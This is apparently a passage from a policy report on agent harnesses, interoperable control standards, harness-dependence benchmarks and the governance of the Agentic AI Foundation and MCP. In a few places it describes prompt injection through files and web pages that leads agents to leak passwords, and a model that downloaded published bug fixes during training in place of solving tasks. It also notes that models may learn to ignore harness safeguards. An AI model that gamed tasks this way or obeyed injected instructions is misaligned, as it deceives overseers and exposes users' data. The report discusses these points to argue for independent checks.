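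Current agents differ from FIPA's in this respect. Today's models can read a tool's plain-language description and do useful work with it, so demand for connections already exists. Control standards are also easier to test than FIPA's logic, because a tester can submit a forbidden call and see whether the host blocks it. The warning from FIPA applies more closely to the parts of a control standard that depend on shared meaning. If two companies apply the label "confidential" to different kinds of file, their agents can follow the same specification and still need a private agreement.

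### The Internet protocols against OSI

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a plan for a complete set of networking standards, and by the mid-1980s its worldwide adoption looked inevitable. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) recounts that almost all governments opposed the rival Internet protocols, TCP/IP, which they saw as non-standard American technology. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. A few years later OSI had stalled and TCP/IP had won.

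IEEE Spectrum attributes much of the failure to OSI's open committees. Each standard went through four stages, and delegates argued over wording such as "will comply" and "should comply". When computer and telecom engineers couldn't agree on a basic design, they included both as options, which made OSI larger and more complex. Equipment makers also had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free.

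Meanwhile, the US government's research agency ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency had paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. In the model's terms, the subsidies lowered c and the cut-off raised x.

Chiappa (2013), who witnessed these events, considers the article accurate but thinks it focuses too much on the standards process. TCP/IP already had more users, and a bigger network is more useful to join. If that is right, better-run committees might not have saved OSI. The two explanations are hard to separate, because OSI's delays gave TCP/IP more time to gain users.

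Like TCP/IP, MCP is free, relatively thin, and had working code early. But a control standard has much less of the pull that Chiappa describes. A computer network is worth little without other people on it, while a company's email rule works whether or not any other company uses the same format. Several control formats could therefore coexist for years, with adapters between them, whereas two incompatible networks would have cut their users off from each other. ARPA also had leverage over its contractors because it ran the network they needed. No single body has that leverage over agents, because each large vendor controls its own harness.

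### Kubernetes and control points in shared code

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, is the most encouraging precedent for shared limits. Google released it as free software in 2014 and passed it to a Linux Foundation body the following year. Google had a much smaller cloud business than Amazon, so its support for portable software fits Katz and Shapiro's finding about smaller firms. In late 2017 Docker and Amazon announced support for Kubernetes too, although each had a competing system.

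Kubernetes also has an interception point. A request to create or change a running program goes to a central server, which can check it with the company's own policy service before accepting it. If that service doesn't respond, a setting determines whether the request fails or proceeds. A company can write a rule once, often in the policy language Rego, and enforce it on Kubernetes systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This does roughly for ordinary programs what a standard autonomy layer would do for agents.

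Cloud companies adopted Kubernetes mainly because customers wanted to run their software on it, and the interception point came with the code. The companies never had to decide whether a control standard was worth adopting by itself. If something similar happened with agents, a harness or development kit would become popular for its convenience, and companies that adopted it would get its control points too.

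The most important weakness in the analogy is that Kubernetes is a shared implementation, while leading agent products such as Claude Code and Codex have separate harnesses. Each vendor has commercial reasons to keep its own. Kubernetes rules also tend to concern well-defined facts, such as how much memory a program may use. A rule for an agent may depend on whether a paragraph in an email came from a confidential file, and a common code base would not make that much easier to determine.

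### What procurement and liability could change

Customers gain most from common limits, so they are the obvious ones to pay vendors to adopt them. In the table's second case, where e = 4, adoption stopped at 20%. Suppose large buyers offer compliant vendors enough extra business to add 1 to each one's benefit. The second group's total rises to 4.8, so it adopts. The third group's total then reaches 4.6 and the last group's 4.4, so both adopt too. The buyers could then withdraw the extra business, because even the last group gets 1 + 4 = 5 from staying, which is more than the cost.

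The effect of a temporary push would not always last. If e, a vendor's benefit from other vendors' controls, were only 2, a premium of 2 would also bring in every group, but all except the first would eventually drop the standard after the premium ended. Because e may well be this small, buyers should probably expect to keep the requirement in their contracts.

The federal OSI mandate shows why the form of that requirement matters. It named a standard whose development was behind schedule, while TCP/IP was already available for free. Buyers of agents could avoid this by asking for behaviour they can test now. A contract might require the product to pause before every tool call, send the arguments to the buyer's policy service, and block the call if no answer arrives. If the contract cited one of the control standards, it would need to name the exact version and any optional parts.

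The law also affects whether outsiders can build adapters. Katz and Shapiro note that strict, broad patents push companies towards standards they must agree on jointly, while looser protection lets one company act alone. A vendor's licence terms could have a similar effect if they restricted how other programs use its hooks.

Liability would work less directly. If the company deploying an agent has to pay when a sales report reaches an outsider, it has more reason to buy controls, but this affects the vendor only through what the customer will pay for them. If the vendor shares the liability, its own standalone benefit from controls rises. It might welcome interception points because they could help it argue that the customer's rule was at fault, or avoid them because one that fails could become grounds for a claim.

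In either case, liability gives companies a reason to have an effective control, but a proprietary control can work as well as a common one. A common format benefits customers who run agents from several vendors, so their purchasing departments are more likely than the courts to push for one.

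## Whether models will stay separable from the software around them

Kubernetes' control points spread because rival cloud companies all ran the same code. A popular harness could spread common control points for agents in the same way, but only if models from different makers work well in it. If each model works properly only in its maker's harness, a common layer would require every vendor to implement a shared specification separately. Researchers can measure how much models and harnesses depend on each other by keeping one fixed and changing the other.

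### One model in several harnesses

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, and two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The 60 tasks included scheduling meetings from emailed instructions and writing programs from undocumented code. A typical task took about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls. Every run started from the same files in an isolated container. Fixed checks graded the files and messages the agent produced, and an AI judge graded what those checks couldn't, such as the quality of a written report.

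| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 50.3% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 50.7% | 8.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 42.6% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 46.4% | 15.4 points |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.3% | 48.1% | 18.2 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 5.1 points |

Within OpenClaw, the best and worst of these four models are 16.5 points apart, slightly less than the gap between MiMo V2 Pro's best and worst scores across harnesses. GPT 5.4 came first in every harness, but three different models took second place, depending on the harness. The choice of model still matters more overall, since the 19 models that Ding and colleagues tested in OpenClaw scored between 19.3% and 62.2%.

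Part of the spread comes from differences in speed. Each task had a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes, and runs in Claude Code more often hit the limit before the agent had produced anything to grade. A company that can wait longer would probably see smaller gaps. With only 60 tasks, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Harness-Bench*, with ten newer models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Programs scored the finished files and records, without an AI judge. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Each combination ran only once per task, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

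Part of Qwen's collapse came from calling tools that Goose doesn't have. In the logs of 261 runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 such calls, and 68 of them were to `read` or `read_file`. In Goose, models are supposed to read text files with shell commands. OpenCode has a `read` tool, and Qwen made no such mistakes there. Other models in Goose switched to the shell and carried on.

Yao and colleagues' most useful result for a common layer comes from comparing a single shared harness with a separate choice for each model. On held-out tasks, the separate choices changed mean scores by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A company that wants one set of controls would therefore lose little by using one harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that one harness, Hermes Agent, led with all three models it compared on coding tasks,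 but Hermes led for only one of the ten models on Yao and colleagues' general tasks.

The evidence that models do best in their own maker's harness is mixed. In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT 5.4 did best in OpenAI's Codex, by 6.1 points. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, in which proprietary models also did best in their makers' harnesses. But on Yao and colleagues' own general tasks, all three GPT-5.6 models scored higher in another harness than in Codex. The strongest scored 73.1 in OpenClaw and 69.8 in Codex. On a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, two of the three did best in Codex.

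### One harness with several models

The reverse experiment tests whether a harness tuned for one model helps another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used an automatic method to improve a harness while it ran GPT-5.4, then froze the harness and put Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside it. Sonnet scored 73.8%, up from 70.0% in the basic starting harness.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a similar gain within one company's models. A harness tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points, from 30.0% with the default harness. A harness tuned by a rival method, also with Opus, raised Haiku's score by only 0.2 points. Harness improvements can therefore carry over to another model, but a buyer would have to test whether a particular improvement does.

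### How training ties a model to its harness

Both kinds of experiment use finished models. A model can become more closely tied to the software around it earlier, during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the choices that led to success are made more likely. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes how this works through a real harness. A program between the harness and the model records every request and reply. Another scores the finished work, and training then adjusts the model according to the score.

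A vendor might train a model inside its own product because the model then performs better there. A small Qwen model scored 18.5 in Claude Code before this training and 42.1 after it. But a model trained in a single harness can learn habits that work only there. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of a coding model, describes how such a model may depend on the order in which the harness arranges the conversation history, or on the harness's cues for when to reflect and when to stop.

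Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resulting loss. They divided a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tool interface, the format of results, the handling of long conversations, and the workflow. Three versions of each part gave 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tool interface replaced names such as `execute_bash` with meaningless identifiers. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single harness and another in 18 variants.

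| Training | Score in the original harness | Average in 18 unseen variants | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 variants | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The copy trained in one harness scored 11.7 points lower in the unseen variants and 13.8 points lower in Claude Code. Varied training nearly closed the first gap and barely lowered the score in the original harness, but it narrowed the Claude Code gap only to 10.0 points.

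Training may not explain all of that remaining gap. The small Qwen model in *ClawGym II* scored 35.0 in OpenClaw and 18.5 in Claude Code before any training in either. *Harness-S* (2026), which also trains a model across related harnesses, likewise reports gains that carry over to Claude Code and OpenClaw but lower scores there than in the home harness.

Training a model in one harness usually helps it a little in others. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model in ZeroClaw, a lightweight version of OpenClaw. Its score rose by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. When they trained it in all three, the gains were 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points, so varied training produced a better model even in ZeroClaw. Training in a single harness can also lower a model's score elsewhere. On a set of professional tasks, the score of Bai and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter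 model in Claude Code fell from 6.8 to 5.8 after training in a different harness.

Some laboratories already train against this problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, treats variety in harnesses as a training goal alongside variety in tasks. Xiaomi built small harnesses with interchangeable parts for training instead of using several commercial ones, such as Codex and its own MiMo Code. The commercial products contain safeguards and instructions that the training score doesn't measure, so a model can learn to ignore them.

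Training that rewards a model only for finishing the task does not reward it for obeying an approval rule in its prompt. A check outside the model would still block an unapproved action, but the model might respond badly to being blocked if that rarely happened in training.

The measured losses come from models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the models in leading commercial agents. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that at least one major vendor's models still work well in different harnesses. Commercial incentives could change that, because a vendor that sells the model and harness together has less reason to pay for training across varied harnesses than a developer whose customers run its model in many of them.

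### Similar designs and compatible ones

Liu found that harnesses from separate teams have become similar. Besides the features already described, many shorten a long conversation in two stages, first deleting old tool results and then having a model summarise the rest. Many can also resume an interrupted session. Liu attributes this to shared practical problems, such as agents that lose the state of a task or repeat an action after an interruption. The similarity probably makes it easier to move a model between harnesses, because the basic loop stays the same.

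Similar parts of different agents are still not interchangeable. Claude Code keeps a project's instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, Cursor uses `.cursor/rules`, and a coding agent called Cline uses `.clinerules`. A developer can copy text from one file to another in a minute, but moving a half-finished job is harder. OpenAI's programming interface can return a shortened conversation in an encoded form that people can't read, so a company probably couldn't hand the job to another vendor's agent with its memory intact.

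Harnesses can be similar without being compatible, because compatibility requires agreement on details such as names, fields and the meaning of each reply. Both harnesses gave Qwen a way to read files, but its failures in Goose show how much one name can matter. Permission checks also differ in these details, so the company still needs a separate email rule for each harness. Liu also found that only some harnesses keep records in a form that survives a software upgrade.

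### What better models could absorb

A common layer might also lose its purpose if models became good enough to do the harness's work themselves. Liu considers this an open question but sees the opposite trend, because people give better models more ambitious jobs, which require more from the harness. Much of Liu's evidence comes from agents built on GPT-4, so newer tests are better evidence.

Those tests give absorption some support. In Yao and colleagues' study, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76), which we would expect if strong models can make up for a poor harness. Even so, the share of tasks that the strongest GPT-5.6 model fully completed ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes.

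Extra support can also help a strong model more than a weak one. When Ding and colleagues gave the agents skills for particular jobs, GPT 5.4 gained 5.2 points, while the three weaker models changed by between −0.1 and +3.7. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) found that a bare loop did worst of eight harnesses, but it used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

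Whatever the pace, absorption would affect some functions of a harness much more than others.

| Function | Could a better model take it over? |
|---|---|
| Breaking a job into steps | Mostly |
| Recovering from a failed tool call | Mostly |
| Choosing what to remember | Partly, since other software must store it between sessions |
| Deciding whether an action is allowed | No, if the decision is meant to check the model |
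| Holding passwords and keys | No, if the company wants to limit how the model uses them |
| Recording what happened | No, if the record is meant to test the model's own account |

A permission check is useful because it can refuse what the model proposes, so it needs to be independent of that model in a way that a plan does not. If the same model proposes and approves an email, a single mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a file can produce both the email and the approval. A second model can do the checking, as in Claude Code's classifier, as long as the harness enforces its answer.

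Xiaomi's experience training MiMo shows why an instruction is a weak substitute. In early experiments, the model sometimes downloaded a published fix for a software bug instead of working one out. The engineers told it not to do this, but they also cut off its network access and deleted leftover files that revealed solutions. They then had another agent look for loopholes, and it found many they had missed.

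Memory and records are easy to confuse because a harness may use one conversation log for both. A model that summarises a long session may need only the summary to continue, but an auditor needs the full log, since the summary may omit the step that went wrong. Liu recommends keeping the summaries as records, but it would be safer to keep the full log outside the model as well.

If models absorb planning and much of memory, harnesses will have fewer reasons to differ, and the autonomy layer will make up more of what remains in them. That should make a standard easier to write. But vendors may instead move these functions into their own hosted services, as OpenAI has done with encoded summaries, leaving customers with less they can inspect or replace.

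### Agents as translators

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents can connect services without everyone adopting one standard. An agent can read the descriptions of two interfaces and work out that `to` in one means `recipient_address` in the other. It can then write a short program to convert between them, which anyone can reuse. If a service has no programming interface, the agent can operate its website as a person would. Connecting services therefore takes little work, and a company gains less from keeping its interface closed, although its terms of service may still forbid automated access.

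The ability this argument relies on has improved quickly. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best success rate rose from 8.9% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.2% for people. But that still means more than one task in four fails, and small error rates compound over long jobs. Liu calculates that if each step works 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

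A converter that an agent writes once is more dependable, because engineers can test it and it behaves the same way every time. It can still be wrong from the start or break when an interface changes. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent or omit a correspondence between fields, which can corrupt data without anyone noticing.

The two methods also differ in cost. A converter needs the model only when someone writes or repairs it, while an agent working through a website needs the model for every task. GPT 5.4 cost an average of $0.33 per task in Ding and colleagues' OpenClaw runs, or $3,300 a month for 10,000 tasks, though sending an email is a much shorter task than theirs. Even if converters are cheap, each pairing of an agent product with a tool could still need its own, which someone has to test and update.

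Security is the weakest part of the case. Marro and Torr note that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions nobody asked for. An agent that signs in to a website as the user is also not restricted by a narrow access token.

Marro and Torr propose three protections. A signed document would list what each agent may access, how often, and what authority it may pass on. A policy checker would test every action against that document before the action runs. The third protection would stop the agent or undo its actions. They also want open protocols such as MCP and A2A, with adapters between them. The adapters would reduce the need for a common data format, but the plan still includes much of what a standard autonomy layer would do.

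### Translating a permission rule

Engineers can test a data conversion by converting the sales figures to the new format and back, then comparing the result with the original. A permission rule is harder to test because it also has to cover actions that no agent has tried yet. If A is the set of actions the original rule allows and B is the set the translated rule allows, a safe translation requires:

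B ⊆ A

The translation must allow nothing that the original forbids. B should also stay close to A, or agents will stop unnecessarily. If B wrongly allows an action, the error can go unnoticed for months because ordinary work may never involve that action.

The company's ban on emailing sales reports to outsiders could fail when translated from one harness to another. If the first harness's mail tool has only a `to` field and the second's also has `cc` and `bcc`, a translation that matches the rule field by field checks only `to`, so an outsider can still be copied on the report. If the second harness doesn't track which files are sales reports, the translator has to choose between blocking all outside email, which is safe but inconvenient, and dropping the restriction. The translation must also preserve what happens when the policy service is down, since products have different defaults.

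Simple rules can be tested exhaustively. With three tools, two kinds of recipient and two sensitivity labels, there are only 12 cases, so a test program can submit them all to both harnesses and compare the verdicts. A model could draft the translation, the program could test it, and a person could approve it before ordinary code enforces it. This is much safer than having a model reinterpret the rule before every action. The model should draft the translation away from untrusted text, such as an unknown server's tool descriptions, which might lead it to loosen the rule. Rules that depend on judgement, such as whether a paragraph draws on a confidential file, can't be tested exhaustively because they have no short list of cases.

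A translated rule also needs support from the vendor's harness. If the harness doesn't pause before a tool call and pass the recipient's address to the customer's policy engine, rewording the rule won't make it do so. Capable translators could therefore make a single policy language less important, but vendors would still have to make their harnesses pause and supply the facts the rule depends on.

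## Who writes the standards

Vendors will make their harnesses pause and pass on the facts needed to apply a rule only if a customer, a standard or a law gives them a reason to. An industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, now hosts most of the formats that competing agents share, but it can't require anyone to use them. Governments can impose rules, but those that apply to agents so far mostly leave the technical formats to industry.

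### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software such as Kubernetes, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP to it, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed the Goose harness. The launch announcement names 49 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Membership reached 146 in February 2026, 247 in August and 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

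This fast growth in membership is weak evidence that anyone uses the formats. A firm with fewer than 100 employees can join for $5,000 to $10,000, and the published membership terms do not require members to implement anything.

A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Google had already donated it to the Linux Foundation, so this was a transfer within that organisation. By then A2A had absorbed one competitor, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, and had reached a stable first version in March, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

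The same board now oversees money and membership for MCP and A2A, but separate groups of engineers still control each project's technical direction. The board therefore can't order them to resolve the projects' overlap on long-running tasks.

### What the foundation hosts and what it lacks

In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that companies want the whole stack to be open, not just one protocol. The foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, and they cover the stack unevenly.

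| Part | Projects |
|---|---|
| Connecting agents to tools | MCP |
| Handing tasks to other agents | A2A |
| Written guidance for agents | AGENTS.md, Agent Skills |
| Calling models | Open Responses |
| Gateways for agent traffic | agentgateway, Agent Router |
| Harness | Goose |
| Sandbox | OpenSandbox |
| Environments for training agents | OpenEnv |

No project defines a common format for limits, with fixed interception points that every harness must offer. None is devoted to agent identity and delegated authority, or to a common record of what an agent did. The two gateways can apply a company's policies to the traffic passing through them, but an action that Claude Code takes on the worker's own computer may never reach a gateway.

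The foundation's board has set up seven working groups to propose solutions to these gaps, including one on identity and trust and another on observability and traceability. Meanwhile, the missing formats are coming from Microsoft, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance. Docker, a member of the foundation, has added another. Version 3 of its Sandbox Kit Spec puts an agent's permissions in the same package as its software, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

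The foundation's entry rules may explain part of the gap. Until late summer 2026, a project needed wide use in production to join, which would have excluded any of the new control formats. Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, calls this the wrong test for such a young field in *Catch Them Early* (2026). The foundation's board and technical committee have since added a Sandbox phase for early projects (unrelated to software sandboxes). To enter this phase, a project needs working code, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that it should exist. It gets basic infrastructure but no funding or marketing.

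The project then has twelve months to apply for the next phase, Growth, which requires that two unaffiliated organisations use it in production and that at least two have contributed code over six months. The Agent Control Standard is at version 0.1.0 and has proposed adapters, so it looks suited to the Sandbox phase, although OWASP already hosts it. If any control format did enter the Sandbox, the deadline would give buyers a public test of whether companies use it.

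### Who pays and who votes

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its membership fees. Companies that join must also belong to the Linux Foundation, and those that aren't yet members pay $5,000 to $20,000 more than the fees listed here.

| Tier | Fee | Seats on the governing board | Seats on the technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight members) | $350,000 | One each | One each |
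| Gold | $200,000 | One shared, filled by election | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, government bodies) | Free | None | None |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight Platinum places at the launch, so a company that joins now can't buy a guaranteed seat.

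The foundation's announcements name at least 46 Gold members. At list prices, they would contribute $9.2 million (46 × $200,000), compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members (8 × $350,000). Gold members probably supply much more money than Platinum members but share a single board seat.

The Agentic AI Foundation listed eight people on its governing board in July 2026. Amazon's David Nalley was chair and Google's April Kyle Nassi was treasurer. Anthropic, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a representative, and Zhong Wu of Shopify represented the Gold members. Block is entitled to a seat, but nobody from Block was listed. Anthropic chairs the technical committee and Microsoft co-chairs it.

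The board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. A new project needs the support of a majority of the whole technical committee, or five of its eight members, before it goes to the board. The eight launch companies therefore decide which formats the foundation backs. Microsoft has a vote on both bodies and also promotes its own control specification. It would have a conflict of interest if a rival format applied, but could block the application only if at least three other committee members joined it.

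On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, one participant thought the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Re*, replied with links to the membership fees of the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source body. That is a fair answer about fees, but it doesn't address the closed top tier, which matters more. The foundation has softened its wording, though the seats are the same. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, an earlier version of the membership page, offered Platinum members "influence" over the budget and the approval of projects, while the current page offers "direct input" on strategy, projects and policy.

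### Who approves a change to MCP

None of these fees buys a vote on the MCP specification. Under MCP's published governance rules, individuals hold the technical roles and no company has a reserved seat. Maintainers look after particular components, such as a development kit. Core Maintainers steer the specification and meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers and can veto any decision.

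Model Context Protocol (2025) told users that little would change when Anthropic donated the protocol, because the board would handle money and membership while the project kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction. On paper, the maintainers are largely independent of the board. The main exception is that any change to MCP's governance rules also needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that formally houses the project.

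The protocol's independence from Anthropic is open to question, because both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work there. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026, along with the appointment of Amazon's Clare Liguori as a Core Maintainer. The other Core Maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who also sits on the foundation's board, and Paul Carleton of Anthropic.

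A Lead Maintainer who changed employer would keep the role, so the two top posts don't belong to Anthropic. But for now, Anthropic's employees can veto a proposal that would hurt its business. Engineers at other companies can't remove that veto on their own, because only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it.

Several things restrain the Lead Maintainers. Under the project's rules, they are expected to explain their reasoning in public, and the project must record its decisions where all maintainers can read them. Their need to keep rivals using the protocol is probably the stronger restraint, since Anthropic would gain little from a veto that drove OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to another format.

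The strongest evidence for neutral stewardship is MCP Apps, the extension for interactive windows, which Anthropic and OpenAI developed together and launched in January 2026. It drew on OpenAI's kit for building apps and on a community project. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the foundation's neutral governance with making the collaboration possible. Nalley chairs the foundation's board, however. OpenAI had also supported MCP since spring 2025, long before the foundation existed, so some collaboration would probably have happened anyway. Neutral governance may still have made it easier for OpenAI to contribute its work to a protocol that a competitor had invented.

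A2A's backers make a similar argument. More than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors, and the foundation believes such a group can stay together only if no participant controls its governance. MCP's budget and name come closer to meeting that condition than its specification does, because two people at one company have final authority over the specification.

### What the right to copy protects

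Anyone who disliked where the maintainers were taking MCP could fork it, which means copying the project and developing it separately. MCP's code and specification carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. Nobody can revoke the licence for versions already released. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so no single owner could take the whole project private. A company may build a closed product from the code, but the open version stays available.

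The licence doesn't cover the name, so under the Linux Foundation's trademark rules a breakaway group would have to call its protocol something else. It would also start without the official registry, the existing maintainers and, most importantly, users. An assistant that supports only MCP can't use a mail server that supports only the new protocol. Anyone can copy MCP in an afternoon, but the copy becomes a real alternative only when several large clients switch to it at about the same time.

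A threat to fork is therefore credible from a group such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but much less so from a small toolmaker with the same legal rights. A small firm's protection comes mostly from the chance that bigger companies share its complaint.

Forking also has no effect on software outside the project. A company that forked MCP still couldn't change when Claude Code asks for approval, because that setting is part of Anthropic's harness. Goose, by contrast, is a complete open harness, so its users could add any interception points they wanted.

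### One change from proposal to release

Removing MCP's opening handshake took 405 days. The proposal, "Make MCP Stateless", aimed to make MCP easier to run at scale. Model Context Protocol's list dates it to 18 June 2025, six weeks before the project had a formal process for handling proposals.

*Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed roles and decision rules for the project on 8 July, and they were introduced on 31 July. Since then, anyone has been able to submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Maintainers review it and one of them may sponsor it, after which the Core Maintainers discuss it and vote.

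The handshake proposal is number 2575, which falls among proposals from April 2026, so its formal text was probably written about ten months after the idea arose. A companion proposal, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), had argued in March for removing sessions as well, because clients still disagreed after more than a year about what a session was. Alexander, a Core Maintainer, both wrote and sponsored it. An outsider would have faced the same vote, but would first have had to persuade a maintainer to sponsor the idea.

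Both proposals reached "Final" status and are listed first among the major changes in the specification released on 28 July 2026. The companion proposal took 139 days from its creation to that release, about a third as long as the first.

The maintainers can vote to change the specification, but they can't update other people's servers, so the old handshake was still common in November. Their power is mainly over what new software will support and how long the old features stay in the specification.

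### Public bodies and binding rules

Public bodies differ from the foundation mainly in that they can make a text binding, but most of their texts on agents are not binding.

| Text | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| MCP, A2A and the foundation's other formats | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's guidance on agent identity | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| IETF and W3C standards | Nobody by law, though products that skip them may not work with others |
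| European standards supporting the AI Act | Nobody, but following them makes it easier to show compliance with the Act |
| The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use such systems in the EU, once the rules apply |
| China's recommended national standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them |
| China's mandatory national standards | Companies whose products or services the standard covers |

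NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols. Its work on identity has since produced guidance, including the October tenets, but no agent standard or working demonstration. NIST is not a regulator, but federal agencies must follow some of its security standards, so a later one on agents could affect vendors through government purchasing.

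By October NIST had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate member, which lets it take part in discussions but not vote. This suits NIST, which wants industry to lead, and leaves decisions about the formats to the companies that sell agents.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting legal requirements for the autonomy layer. It has no separate category for agents, so the requirements depend mainly on what an agent does. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that emails sales reports normally would not. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee and interrupt it. The organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated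 products such as medical devices.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are responsible for turning those duties into requirements that a company can test. Their standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Such a standard could define what counts as an adequate log or a working stop control, which would give vendors a strong reason to build both. It would not have to make one vendor's log readable by another's software, and a company with two compliant hiring agents might still have to write its rules separately for each.

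Chinese law separates mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has specified how services must label AI-generated content, including in a file's metadata. This standard covers content, not permissions, but it is a precedent for fixing a technical format by law, and the government could do the same for agents' identities or records.

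The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the W3C have no such power. Their standards matter because other people build on them. Delimarsky brought one IETF standard, RFC 8707, into MCP to tie each access token to its intended service. Much of the IETF's newer work on agents, such as Transaction Tokens, was still in draft when companies began planning around it, and a draft can change or lapse. At the W3C, a community group began work on WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools that an agent can call directly instead of interpreting the page. Community group reports are not W3C standards, so a browser maker can ignore them without violating one.

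### Convergence or regional versions

Standards for connecting agents appear to be converging, including between the United States and China. Huawei has adopted the A2A protocol to connect Celia, the assistant built into its devices, with the agents inside HarmonyOS apps. Tencent's WeChat is using the same protocol to link to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask them to send a message or start a call. These examples come from the foundation, which has an interest in reporting success, but they describe specific products, not just declarations of support.

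Chinese companies have also joined the body that hosts the formats. Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members in February. Alibaba followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and Ant Group had joined by October. None of them can get a Platinum seat while the launch members hold all eight. If political relations worsened, the lack of a Platinum seat could become a reason to fork the formats, and companies of this size could bring enough users to make a fork work.

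Limits, identity and records are more likely to vary by region, because governments have their own views on who must approve an action and what evidence a company must keep. A company with offices in Paris and Shanghai could still use one control format and load a separate set of rules in each place, just as one payroll program can apply two countries' taxes. A government that required its own identifier for agents or its own log format would create extra work. The document agent would then need two identities to make the same PDF, and an auditor would have to match two sets of records to follow one job across the border.

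## Effects on competition

The companies on the Agentic AI Foundation's board compete to sell agents, and the formats they share affect how easily customers can switch between them. Easier switching should put downward pressure on prices. But a company that no longer controls connectors may still control a related service, such as the directory where agents find tools. The owner of a popular shop or messaging service can also block rival agents, whatever protocol they use.

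### The cost of changing suppliers

Suppose a company buys all its agents from one vendor and wants to move to another. The agents use 200 tool connections. Without a shared protocol, engineers need three days to rebuild and test each connection for the new vendor's harness, which comes to 600 days. With a shared protocol, they spend two days changing the configuration and a quarter of a day retesting each connection, which comes to 52 days in total. All these figures are invented.

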